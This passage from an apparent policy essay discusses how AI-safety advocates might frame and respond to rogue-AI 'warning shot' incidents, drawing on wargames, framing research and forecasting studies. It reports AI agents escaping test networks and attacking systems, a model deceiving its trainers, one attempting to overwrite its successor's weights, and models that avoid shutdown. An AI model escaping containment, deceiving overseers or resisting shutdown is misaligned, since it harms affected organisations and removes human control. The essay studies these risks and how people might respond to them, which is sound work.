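Once they knew that the AI was rogue, players in every run wanted to attack it. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted targeted shutdowns, backup systems and a private channel to China. Some players in every run argued that the country would need AI for cyber defence. Smith and colleagues list a matching plan to continue AI research and development during a cyberattack. None of the capabilities and plans they list would limit the training of more capable models.

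That absence should worry advocates of restraint, but it doesn't prove that officials would reject limits. Smith and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive. The players discussed options that their fictional staff had prepared, and the agents had already spread. The players also didn't know which developer, if any, had made the agents, so they had no obvious company to restrain. OpenAI's admission after July's attack removed that obstacle.

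RAND Europe, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran exercises for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Players knew which company had made the model, and the government had backed that company. Some proposals included restricting access to the model, which would be restraint if a government made it binding. But officials also saw that acting against the company meant admitting their own failure and hurting a national asset. They lost most of their leverage in the second turn, when a freely downloadable model of equal ability appeared. This scenario was about misuse, so it is only indirect evidence about rogue AI.

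Role-play is a poor basis for predicting what a government will do. Girven of RAND, describing 52 sessions across nine scenarios, says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". Players don't face voters, risk losing campaign donors or take calls from angry technology executives. Several measures they asked for did appear after the real incidents of 2026, including a bill on shutdown powers and an agreement with China on an incident channel. But nobody in the exercise played a president who thought the danger was a hoax. The exercises are better evidence of which options officials think of under pressure and what they find they lack.

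### Forms of engagement and their safeguards

Joint exercises are probably the safest place to start, because they need no classified information. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister, held a full-day exercise that led to a public report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. RAND plans further runs of its rogue AI scenario with more carefully developed courses of action. Safety groups could offer one in which the government stops the developer from training more capable models for 60 days. If only half the teams received that option, the organisers could tell whether officials reject a pause or don't think of it. The organisers should agree beforehand to publish the options players rejected as well as those they chose, so that an agency can't use the exercise only to justify new weapons.

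Advisers with security clearances could help during an outbreak, when an agency has evidence it can't release. A coalition of safety groups could choose a few people for this role, while everyone else continues to work only from public information. The advisers should serve for a fixed term, take no money from the agency, and have no part in writing their organisations' public positions. Their organisations should announce the role and its limits. They should also get written permission for the advisers to give the same classified advice to the congressional committees that oversee the agency, so that one official can't suppress it. Each organisation should decide in advance what would make it withdraw, such as a request to help build an offensive agent.

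Agreed standards of evidence would let officials and outside experts judge an incident by the same rules. The standards could list the logs a developer must preserve and the signs that distinguish an accident from a criminal's instructions or a state's attack. They could also set the point at which an incident becomes a national crisis. Without such a threshold, the European players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. "Not yet known" should be an acceptable finding, because pressure to name a culprit could lead to a false accusation against China. The investigators, not the developer, should choose which period and which records to examine. As a safeguard, the government should publish the standards before an incident and then explain within about two weeks how the evidence met them, leaving out details that would help another attacker.

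If a civilian agency led the response, the first plan to reach the president would be less likely to be a military one. CISA could lead the defence of networks, while CAISI explained the model's behaviour and the NSA supplied intelligence. If CISA led alone, it would probably recommend patches, because its job is to protect networks. The law should therefore require the civilian agencies to present at least one option that limits the developer. They would also need their own budget and the same access to models and logs as the NSA. Otherwise they would lead in name only, and officials would turn to the agency that already had the model.

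## What should advocates say in the first hours and weeks?

A civilian agency can include limits on a developer in the president's options, but officials will also consider what the public thinks went wrong. After an outbreak, journalists want an explanation days or weeks before investigators have one, and companies and security officials will offer theirs at once. Advocates of restraint need an account that links the event to the way companies develop AI, ends with a specific request, and will stay accurate whatever investigators find later.

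### Episodic and thematic stories

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar divided news coverage into episodic stories, which are about a particular case, such as one man who can't find work, and thematic stories, which are about the general problem, such as national unemployment. He found that most coverage of public issues is episodic, according to the FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017). An episodic story about the July attack would describe one company that tested its models carelessly. A thematic story would present the attack as a result of how the whole industry trains and tests AI, and would mention similar incidents at other companies.

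Iyengar (1987), in *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, tested whether such differences change how people explain a problem. According to 2008 course notes on the study, participants watched seven news stories, one of which he had altered, and then answered open-ended questions. People who saw a story about an unemployed person supported President Reagan more than people who saw one about high unemployment, apparently because they attributed the problem to the individual rather than the government.

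Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise Iyengar's experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment. After thematic coverage, people blamed failed government programmes, the political climate or economic conditions, but after episodic coverage of poverty, they were more likely to blame the poor. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) made a similar argument about terrorism. He thought episodic television news leads viewers to blame private actors, and so hides the problem's connection to what political leaders did or failed to do.

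The best reason for advocates to prefer a thematic account is that people who blame one company's engineers may want the company to fire someone or pay a fine, but have no reason to ask what its competitors are training.

But a good frame won't win the argument by itself. Simmons (2019) tested both kinds of story on a police shooting. The episodic version stressed the officer's excellent record, and the thematic one stressed racial differences between the police department and the community. The evidence for framing effects was inconclusive, but people's race and ideology significantly affected whom they blamed. *Real, but Limited*, an analysis of 138 framing experiments, found medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in the more realistic studies, where people heard competing frames, as they certainly will after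 an outbreak.

A thematic story does not always favour restraint either. "America and China are in a race" also describes the general situation and makes the government responsible for acting, so advocates have to choose which general problem to describe.

### Is the story settled within 72 hours?

A playbook that circulates among AI safety advocates says that within 48 to 72 hours of an event, the leading news media largely settle whether people see it as episodic or thematic. It credits this to research by Iyengar and Robert Entman, another scholar of political communication, but names no study and gives no measurements.

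Iyengar's experiments don't support the figure. He chose which story each group saw and asked for their explanations afterwards, so he could show that a frame changed people's answers, but not how long frames compete in a real debate before one prevails. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) describe this as a general weakness of the field, because most framing research looks at a single moment while political debates take place over time.

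The events of 2026 don't fit a three-day deadline very well either. The AI Kill Switch Act met it, but many members of Congress didn't take an interest until September, and security professionals were still arguing publicly in the middle of that month about what the incidents meant. One case can't show how quickly people usually settle on an explanation, and officials may have made up their minds in private much earlier than the public did.

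Advocates should still be quick, because journalists quote the people they can reach, and an official who has already announced a remedy will be reluctant to withdraw it. But they shouldn't guess at the cause on the first day to meet a deadline, or give up a few days later if the first headlines were bad.

### Elmore's three conditions

People may need to know something about AI before any explanation, however quick, makes sense to them. Holly Elmore, who founded the protest group PauseAI US, argues this in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She thinks an event works as a warning shot for someone under three conditions:

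- It provides evidence that the person already knows would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
- The person can recognise that evidence quickly.
- It indicates what to do next.

Her main example is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She already knew the arguments among linguists and computer scientists about whether a machine could ever use language like a human. When she saw ChatGPT do it, she concluded at once that AI would surpass humans in her lifetime, and within months she left her job in another field and founded the group. By her account, she had done most of the thinking before ChatGPT appeared.

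She contrasts this with a hypothetical disaster in which an AI system that runs intensive care equipment kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and those who accept the finding may disagree about what it means.

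Experts can fail to recognise a warning too. Elmore says people in AI safety used to agree that they would want to shut everything down if they saw an AI system deceive its trainers. Then an experiment at Anthropic produced such behaviour, and they argued about whether it was what they had meant.

For these reasons, she recommends educating the public before an incident happens. She would teach a general view of the danger and avoid relying on specific scenarios, because listeners tend to mistake a scenario for a prediction and then fail to recognise a disaster that looks different. Her general view is that companies should, by default, stop developing more capable AI until there is time for safety research and proper regulation. People can hold that view without knowing how the technology works.

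Her conditions explain some of what went wrong in July. Few people had heard that an AI agent might attack a company to trick a scoring program, so they couldn't easily recognise the attack as evidence of anything. But the conditions rest mostly on her own experience, and she was unusually well prepared. ChatGPT also led companies and investors to put far more money into AI. They recognised its importance as quickly as she did but drew the opposite conclusion, so the third condition probably matters most in whether people respond with restraint.

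### What frozen lakes suggest about AI incidents

People may also miss a danger because it grows gradually. Drawing on climate research, the playbook recommends showing people whether something happened instead of a slowly changing number. Rachit Dubey and his colleagues tested this idea in a series of experiments reported in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell et al.).

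The researchers recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the graphs so that their trends were equally strong. Everyone then answered, on a scale from 1 to 10, "how much do you think Townsville has been affected by climate change?"

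The lake group's average rating was 7.5, and the temperature group's was 6.6. The lake group also thought that temperatures had changed more, even though only the temperature group had seen them. The peer-reviewed version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), puts the main effect at 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the graphs made no difference.

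A second experiment, with 398 people, suggested a reason. Both trends were gradual, but about 73 percent of those who saw lake graphs thought they contained a sudden change, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperature graphs. A third experiment, with 247 people, used records from five real lakes and found a similar gap, 7.8 versus 6.7.

The playbook is wrong to say that these experiments showed people resetting their idea of what is normal every few years. Liu and colleagues mention earlier research on how people get used to worsening conditions, but leave it to future studies to test whether yes-or-no data would slow this down. Their participants saw 80 years of data in one sitting, whereas news about AI arrives gradually. The experiments also measured how serious people thought the change was, not which policies they supported.

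Advocates could publish a monthly record of whether any agent from a leading developer had reached a computer it wasn't allowed to use. Readers would probably find this easier to follow than a benchmark score that rises by a few points. But the record would depend on what counts as an escape and whether anyone detects it. If Congress made reporting compulsory, recorded escapes could rise suddenly even if the agents behaved as before. Advocates should therefore fix the definition before they start counting and mark the date of any change in reporting rules.

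### The frames that competed in 2026

Brutger and Guisinger (2021) argue that the usual explanations for a factory closing, such as foreign competition or costly government policies, change whom people blame and which policies they want. They tested this with a survey experiment about General Motors plants in the United States and Canada. The rogue AI incidents of 2026 had four main explanations, each implying a different remedy.

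| Frame | What went wrong | Remedy it implies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developers can't make their models stay within limits | Stop training more capable models until they can | Ordinary security might have contained the agents |
| Cybersecurity failure | Companies didn't monitor or contain their agents properly | Better monitoring, narrower permissions and patches | Why the agents attacked anyone when nobody had told them to |
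| Corporate negligence | Companies knew about the risk and carried on | Lawsuits, fines and a duty to disclose | A careful company might lose control too |
| Race with China | The United States might fall behind | More capable American AI and limits on chip exports | American agents caused the damage |

The cybersecurity frame is probably the most dangerous rival for advocates of restraint, because much of it is true. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, interviewed security specialists who took the incidents seriously but rejected the larger conclusion. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, listed steps companies could take, such as limiting what agents may do and detecting unusual behaviour.

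Advocates would do better to agree with most of this than to fight it. OpenAI admitted a failure of alignment, so advocates can support every patch and then ask why the agents tried to get out. Hartman also acknowledged that his controls would reduce capability and speed somewhat. A company that accepts this has already slowed down a little, and a law could require its competitors to do the same. The specialists who spoke to Johnson also criticised the lack of federal oversight and truly independent review, so some of them might support outside investigations even if they would never support a pause.

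The corporate negligence frame is easier to combine with the loss-of-control frame. Jay Clayton has already said, with the administration's authority, that a company is responsible for what its product does, and the groups that sued five AI companies in November used both frames. But the negligence frame could lead to a settlement or a fine, after which the company resumes training. Advocates who use it should say that paying for the damage doesn't make the next model safe.

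Advocates need a separate answer to the argument that America is in an AI race, because an official can accept all their other answers and still conclude that America can't risk stopping. Advocates can reply briefly that a 60-day pause would use up only part of the estimated American lead, and that an agent that ignores its developer may well ignore military commanders too.

### One outbreak in three statements

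Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model. Its agents leave the test network and enter a scheduling system used by 40 clinics, which have to cancel appointments for two days before the company stops the agents. The company says nobody told the agents to do it. How they got out is still unknown. Each of the following statements is compatible with those facts.

| Statement | Policy it invites |
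|---|---|
| "Software from one company's test got into a clinic scheduling system. The company has stopped it. Clinics should check their security today." | Defensive hardening |
| "AI agents disrupted 40 clinics. If China builds agents like these, we will need stronger AI to protect our hospitals." | Military buildup |
| "Forty clinics cancelled appointments after AI agents left a company's test and entered their system. Agents from other companies have escaped too. Companies should stop training more capable models for 60 days while independent investigators find out why." | Restraint |

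The first statement is useful advice that advocates should repeat, but it sounds as if the matter is closed and gives readers no reason to think about other companies. The second presents the same damage as proof of how powerful the agents are. It mentions a rival only hypothetically, but readers may remember China better than they remember the company.

The third statement begins with what people had to go without, because the public reacted more strongly to queues for petrol in 2021 than to more sophisticated attacks. The second sentence connects the incident to earlier ones. Journalists will question this connection most, so the speaker needs a list of those incidents with dates and sources. The statement ends with a request that specifies a length of time, which makes it easier to defend than a call to "slow down AI".

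The statement leaves out superintelligence and extinction. Some advocates would consider this a serious omission, since extinction is the danger they care about most. But Elmore's argument suggests that they should explain that danger in the months before an outbreak. Someone who first hears about human extinction in a story about cancelled appointments may well think the speaker is exploiting the event.

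### Who does what, and when

The playbook recommends that advocates plan in advance for the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month of an incident. They should decide who will draft the public explanation, who will brief policymakers, and which trusted outsiders will support the explanation. They should also decide what to request, prepare answers to the bad responses they expect, and know whom to contact in other countries. The playbook leaves these decisions to each organisation. The table gives one possible set for an outbreak like the one above.

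| | First 72 hours | First week | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | Two or three technical experts whom journalists already know | The same experts, and people affected who want to speak | Independent investigators |
| Who gets a briefing | CISA, CAISI and the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Committees that can demand documents | Sponsors of bills already in Congress |
| Request | Keep all logs and admit outside investigators | Stop training more capable models for 60 days | Add an automatic pause to a bill likely to pass |
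| Response to answer | "The company has fixed it" | "We need better AI to defend ourselves" | "Companies are policing themselves" |
| Contacts abroad | Researchers in any other country the agents reached | Officials who could exchange an incident notice | Supporters of a reciprocal pause |

No American official had clear legal power to order such a pause in December 2026, so in the first week advocates would take the request to the companies and Congress. The companies would probably refuse, but even that could help, because advocates could then tell Congress that they had already sought a voluntary pause.

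The choice of speaker matters too. *What Moves Public Opinion?*, by Page, Shapiro and Dempsey, compared the content of American network television news with changes in people's policy preferences between surveys. News commentators moved opinion very strongly toward their positions, and experts also moved it toward theirs. Popular presidents tended to do the same, but unpopular ones did not. Special interest groups tended to move opinion away from their positions. The study covers an era when most Americans got their news from a few television networks, and it compares trends instead of testing speakers in an experiment. Still, it suggests that a campaign group should let independent experts explain the event and put its own name mainly on the request.

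Those experts must be free to disagree with the campaign. If a group calls only on experts who support a pause, journalists will soon notice, and the experts will lose the independence that made them useful.

Organisations also need to agree on the request beforehand, which may be the hardest part. Marketplace described a picnic in a San Francisco park where a couple of dozen people discussed calls to slow AI down. One guest thought better cybersecurity would go a long way and also supported international cooperation to slow the race, another wanted heavy regulation, and a third wanted a complete stop. If all three gave interviews on the first day, viewers would hear three different remedies. They could agree to ask for a 60-day pause without giving up their own goals, as long as those who want more can say so afterwards.

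### Speaking before the facts are known

In the first days, advocates will know very little, and some of what they believe will be wrong. An apparent rogue AI could turn out to be a criminal who took over a company's agents. A group that had blamed the AI would then have damaged its own reputation and made people less likely to believe the next report.

They can reduce this risk by separating what is confirmed, what is unknown, and what the group wants done in the meantime in every statement. In the clinic example, a spokesperson could say that agents entered the system, that nobody knows why, and that the company must keep its logs. If a journalist asks whether the AI did it on purpose, the spokesperson can say "we don't know yet" and explain which records would settle the question and who holds them.

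Advocates should match the size of their request to the evidence. A demand to keep logs is reasonable even if the first reports are mostly wrong. A 60-day pause needs more support, such as confirmation that the agents came from a developer's test and acted without instructions. Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a pause makes sense even when nobody knows whether the harm came from misuse or from the AI itself, since either would show that capabilities are ahead of safety. That is a fair argument for a general pause, but it will not persuade an official who is asked to stop one company's work and thinks a hacker may have been responsible.

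Opponents can easily attack exaggerated claims. Jacob Coxon, the engineer who resigned from Anthropic, told CBS News that people couldn't unplug a frontier model once a company had deployed it, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need extremely expensive machines that essentially exist only in data centres. Johnson reported that Tait put the chance of Anthropic's best models running in the wild at zero.

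A forecast of zero is too confident, since smaller models can do more each year and thieves could rent data centres. But Coxon's claim moved the discussion away from what had actually happened in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage while OpenAI could still switch them off, so he could have made his point by describing those events, without predicting anything about copying.

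Dario Amodei met a similar objection when he warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, stay in place or escape the police. It's better for advocates to leave a prediction out of their first statement unless they can describe the steps that would lead to it and say how likely those steps are.

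Corrections should be as visible as the original claims. A group could keep one public page on each incident, with the time of every change and a list of the group's errors. Opponents will quote that list, but advocates can criticise companies for late disclosure more convincingly if their own record is open.

### Testing the message beforehand

Advocates can find out which explanations work before an outbreak happens. Polls such as the one that Ted Lieu's office cites for his kill switch bill give a rough idea of the public's initial views. But support for a shutdown capability doesn't show how many people would support a pause on training, or how many would change their minds after hearing that China would carry on.

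To find out, researchers could have participants read about the clinic outbreak, clearly labelled as fictional, and then show them one of the three statements or none. To make the test realistic, half of each group would also read a rival statement. Everyone would then say how strongly they support a 60-day pause, more money for military AI, and better network security. Researchers would need all three answers because a frightening message could raise support for a pause but raise support for a buildup even more.

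To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting an effect as large as the one for the lake graphs (*d* = 0.4) takes about 100 people per group. Competing frames usually have smaller effects, and at *d* = 0.2 each group needs about 400. Testing four statements, each with and without a rival, would take eight groups of that size, or 3,200 people. Liu and colleagues paid their participants 40 cents for about two minutes. At that rate, payments would total $1,280, plus the recruitment company's fees.

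Researchers should ask the same people again two weeks later, since an effect that disappears within days would be of little use in a debate that lasts months. If they expect half not to return, they should recruit about twice as many people. They should also publish the results for all the statements, including any that increased support for a military buildup, because other safety groups would otherwise risk using a message that backfires. Opponents could learn from those results too, but they can afford their own experiments.

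## Can a strategy built on warning shots backfire?

Advocates can choose a well-tested message and still make restraint less likely. They might neglect work that would have been useful even without an incident, raise so many alarms that officials stop listening, or prepare so visibly that opponents accuse them of staging the crisis. Advocates have debated most of these dangers among themselves, and the events of summer 2026 gave their opponents more to use against them.

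### Waiting, preparing and provoking

People use "relying on warning shots" to mean three different strategies, and most objections apply to only one or two of them.

People who wait for a warning shot expect it to persuade politicians to act. The essay *Warning Shots* describes how its author once believed that society always works things out, and that some event would alert politicians to the danger and lead them to legislate before it was too late, but now doubts this.

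Advocates can campaign for limits now and also have a bill, contacts and an explanation ready in case an incident makes limits easier to pass. The advocates' playbook takes this approach. It recommends strategies that would work even without a warning shot, and calls relying too heavily on one a common failure.

Provoking means causing an incident, or knowingly letting one happen, to frighten people into acting. The advocates of preparation discussed here reject it. The playbook says it isn't asking anyone to induce a warning shot, because such events are often tragedies and advocates should try to prevent them. A group caught provoking one would also discredit every later warning, including true ones.

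A staged demonstration differs from provocation if it puts nobody at risk and the audience knows who arranged it. One participant in the advocates' online discussions suggested that companies train copies of a model, each with one safety method left out, to see which methods its good behaviour depends on. If such a copy started talking about hacking its developer's servers, officials would have reason to worry without anyone having been hurt. But the July attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills, so anyone who demonstrates dangerous abilities needs better containment than OpenAI had.

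### Is it wrong to hope for an incident?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has often heard people on her own side say that they "just have to hope for warning shots". She finds this callous. Her work is meant to prevent disasters, so she refuses to hope for one, even if it would make her work easier. She also thinks such hope leads people to look for the good side of failure when they should be trying to avoid it.

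The moral part of her objection doesn't depend on evidence, and it is hard to disagree with. But it doesn't apply to preparing for an incident, just as hospitals can rehearse for train crashes without wanting any. A reader of her essay suggested that advocates hope instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when policymakers and the public are unusually attentive. Jacob Coxon's resignation was such a moment, and it didn't require anyone to be harmed.

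The claim about distraction is harder to assess because the evidence is mostly what Elmore has heard colleagues say. She accepts that warning shots overcome denial, show worried people that others are worried too, and make a subject a higher priority for the public. But she expects the benefit to be proportional to the persuasion advocates have done beforehand, much of it through awkward conversations and petitions.

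The same reader replied that advocates should spend their time differently if policy changes in bursts than if opinion shifts gradually. Elmore answered that she didn't deny the bursts, but that nobody could exploit one without groundwork. They disagree less than it first appears, because advocates can start with work that is useful either way, such as the text of a bill, which a sponsor can introduce in a quiet year or a crisis. A list of who answers the phone in the first 72 hours is worth much less if no crisis comes, but it takes only an afternoon to write.

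A group that has prepared for an incident and expects to gain influence from it might be tempted to delay reporting a flaw that could cause one. To guard against this, safety groups can adopt a rule that anyone who finds a way for agents to escape tells the developer and CISA immediately, regardless of the effect on the campaign.

### The event may never come, or may come too late

According to the LessWrong post that proposed the eight criteria for a warning shot, quite possibly no event will produce an adequate response. Its example is COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air in preparation for another pandemic. If deaths on that scale didn't lead to fairly cheap precautions, a smaller AI incident may not lead to expensive ones.

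There may also be no single event to respond to. Researchers at IST expect that people would lose control of AI "gradually, and then suddenly". Each incident in the gradual phase would look manageable, and by the sudden phase officials might have no time to pass even a well-drafted bill.

Another contributor to the advocates' debate distinguishes extinction from a "point of no return", after which AI development can't be reversed even though daily life still seems normal. When the contributor asked a researcher what would make him more worried, the researcher said an AI taking control of a data centre. The contributor thought that would probably be too late.

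A warning could also come too late if hospitals, banks and armies already rely on the model that goes wrong, because switching it off may then look riskier than patching it. The Pentagon faced a version of this problem when it tried to stop its contractors using Anthropic's products. The longer advocates wait for a convincing incident, the more organisations will have a reason to oppose switching the model off.

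These arguments are strong against waiting for a warning shot but weaker against preparing for one, partly because the LessWrong post counts a response only if it would prevent superintelligence. The incidents of 2026 fell far short of prompting that, but they advanced proposals for incident reporting, and an advocate with a good definition of a reportable incident ready could have taken advantage. Still, time is limited, and a group that assigns most of its staff to a crisis plan is relying on the right kind of crisis arriving soon enough.

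### "A conclusion, not a fact"

Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that the idea of a warning shot is circular, because people who won't worry until they see one are in effect asking to be convinced by an event that convinces them. They rarely specify what that event would look like.

People call an incident a warning shot only if nothing very bad happened. Otherwise they would call it a disaster. The AI system must therefore have failed at whatever it was trying to do, so it will look clumsy. Gwern compares such a system to a small child who coldly threatens to kill someone. Adults laugh because they can rely on the child to grow up into a normal person, but nobody can rely on that with AI.

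His main example is Sydney, the threatening persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney told users that it would report them to the police or kill them, which was funny because it could do neither. Microsoft patched the behaviour. People made songs and jokes about Sydney, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". When similar personas appeared in later models, few people thought it was news.

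The Cold War shows how people can read the same near miss in opposite ways. Some see the times commanders almost launched nuclear weapons as proof that the world came close to catastrophe. Others point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and conclude that the system was safer than it looked.

Gwern concludes that there will be no warning shots. If he means that no event can change anyone's mind, he goes too far, since an investigator with long experience of AI risk called the July attack a major warning shot. But he is right that advocates can't settle the matter by pointing at the event. They can partly avoid the circularity by getting people to commit beforehand. One forum participant proposed describing a possible incident to politicians and military officers and asking them to agree that it would require action. An official who had agreed in March that agents attacking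 another company would be a serious sign would find it more awkward to call the July attack a bug. The official could still say that the details were different, so the description would need to be precise.

### What sceptics expected to change their minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to make commitments of roughly this kind (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

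They argued about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which people would not recover. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason for the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

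The researchers also asked what each person would believe if certain events happened by 2030. The table gives medians for some of the most relevant questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's estimate of catastrophe if it happens / if not | Sceptics' estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being switched off | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
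| Developers try to disable an expensive model because it sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| An AI is found to have heavily influenced a democratic election on its own and on purpose | 2% / 0.3% | 20% / 21% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| Two events kill large and increasing numbers of people (ten-minute forecast) | 9% / 0.2% | 37% / 23% | 0.32% / 0.10% |
| The same, after about an hour's thought | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23% | 1.30% / 0.10% |
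| Superforecasters come to see at least a 5% chance of extinction from AI | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |

The first row is the most encouraging for people who prepare for incidents. The sceptics hardly changed their minds after eight weeks of argument, but they expected a finding by evaluators to make them ten times as worried. They distrusted theories with many steps and said they would respond to real demonstrations. So a well-documented incident may persuade people who were unconvinced by years of essays.

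The researchers calculated that learning the answer to the first question would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one was.

This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of seeing evidence that raises their estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is 0.1 percent. Confident sceptics must therefore expect that they probably won't change their minds.

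Advocates may not need to change sceptics' minds very much. One sceptic in the study described 1 percent as a high risk. Another wrote that the policy response should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity was 1 percent or 25 percent. If many officials think like this, an incident that raises their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent could matter more politically than the remaining gap would suggest.

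In ten-minute forecasts, deadly events made the concerned group more worried, but after an hour's thought, their median risk estimate was lower if the deaths occurred than if they didn't. They may have expected the deaths to make governments respond, though this is a guess. It fits with the study's finding that three of the six concerned people who became less worried attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

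Each group also expected to learn most from its own kind of expert. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would become more worried, while for the concerned group it was whether respected alignment researchers would become less worried. The views of alignment researchers made no difference to the median sceptic. A safety group that wants to reach sceptical officials after an incident will probably do better with a former intelligence official or an insurance expert than with another alignment researcher.

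This is weak evidence about what governments will do. The participants predicted their own reactions, and those predictions may be wrong. The sample was tiny, and the researchers calculated the "if not" figures from the other answers. Superforecasters are also unusually willing to revise their estimates, and a senator facing an election may be less willing.

The forecasts predate every incident of 2026. The July attack doesn't clearly match the first question, because OpenAI could still switch its agents off. A question labelled "Cyberattacks" moved the sceptics' forecast only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* says the researchers don't know how people would respond to several surprising events together, which is closer to what happened that summer. The researchers could learn something useful by asking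 the same 22 people again.

### Near misses and patched incidents

An incident can also make people feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, in which luck helped prevent a failure. Managers count a near miss as a success, so they feel less at risk even though the statistical risk hasn't changed. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants data on failures, told only some of them about earlier near misses, and compared the two groups' decisions.

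Later research has found similar reactions elsewhere. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite Dillon and Tinsley's work on space missions and a study of cyberattacks. They also describe older field data showing that people who escaped flood damage by luck became more willing to take risks and let their flood insurance lapse.

Near misses don't always make people complacent. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when they lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using cases such as an oil rig in the path of a storm. It also gives advice on how to communicate about different kinds of near miss, which suggests that complacency depends partly on how people describe the event. An official who hears that OpenAI stopped its agents may be less likely to relax if advocates also explain what those agents could have reached if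 they had entered a hospital network first.

The July attack only partly fits this research. Tinsley and colleagues limit the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance, and exclude disasters that people averted by a last-minute effort. In July, the agents did damage, and people stopped them. But luck affected who the victim was, so the experiments are a reasonable guide to how officials may think about the harm that didn't happen.

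People can also get used to warning shots when they happen repeatedly. Gwern writes that investigators of a plane crash or a steel plant explosion always find many earlier warnings, which accumulated because nothing terrible followed any of them and people had a reason to carry on. AI already has a long list of such episodes. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an OpenAI model that hacked its way to victory in a security contest, and a later version that lied and tried to overwrite its successor's weights. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay written after the July attack, argues that people had ignored nearly all of the many signals in the previous nine months that something like it was possible. It suggests that new letters demanding that OpenAI preserve its data might be a sign of change.

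Companies would patch their models and the public would get used to incidents even if every safety group stayed silent. Silence would probably make the problem worse, since nobody would connect one incident to the next. Advocates contribute to the problem only when they treat one small failure after another as the decisive one.

Advocates can also learn from incidents without depending on public alarm. One critic of Elmore's essay argued that accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them, as investigators do with plane crashes, and that a pause is an illusion because safety researchers need experience of AI in real use. The point about studying accidents is sound and gives advocates a good reason to demand logs. The need for real-world experience is a better argument against an indefinite pause than against a 60-day one, in which investigators would study a failure that had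 already happened.

### The cost of repeated alarms

One question in the playbook is how advocates should choose between reacting to every minor event, which risks a reputation for crying wolf, and waiting for a major one, which risks acting too late. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff.

Suppose that one in ten alarming incidents reveals a serious danger, and that a group raises the alarm after 90 percent of the serious incidents and half of the others. When officials hear the alarm, they should put the chance that the incident is serious at about 17 percent. If the group raised the alarm after only 10 percent of the others, the chance would be 50 percent. A stricter group that raised the alarm after 60 percent of serious incidents and 2 percent of the others would bring the chance to about 77 percent, but it would miss four in ten serious incidents.

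No threshold avoids both errors, but a group can reduce the damage by using several levels of alarm, as weather services do, so that it doesn't have to describe a minor escape in the same terms as a disaster. IST's five levels of severity could be a starting point. The playbook also suggests that the world's AI security institutes might achieve more with one prominent report every six months than with a steady stream of worrying test results. Such a report would suit slow trends but would be no use in the first week of an outbreak.

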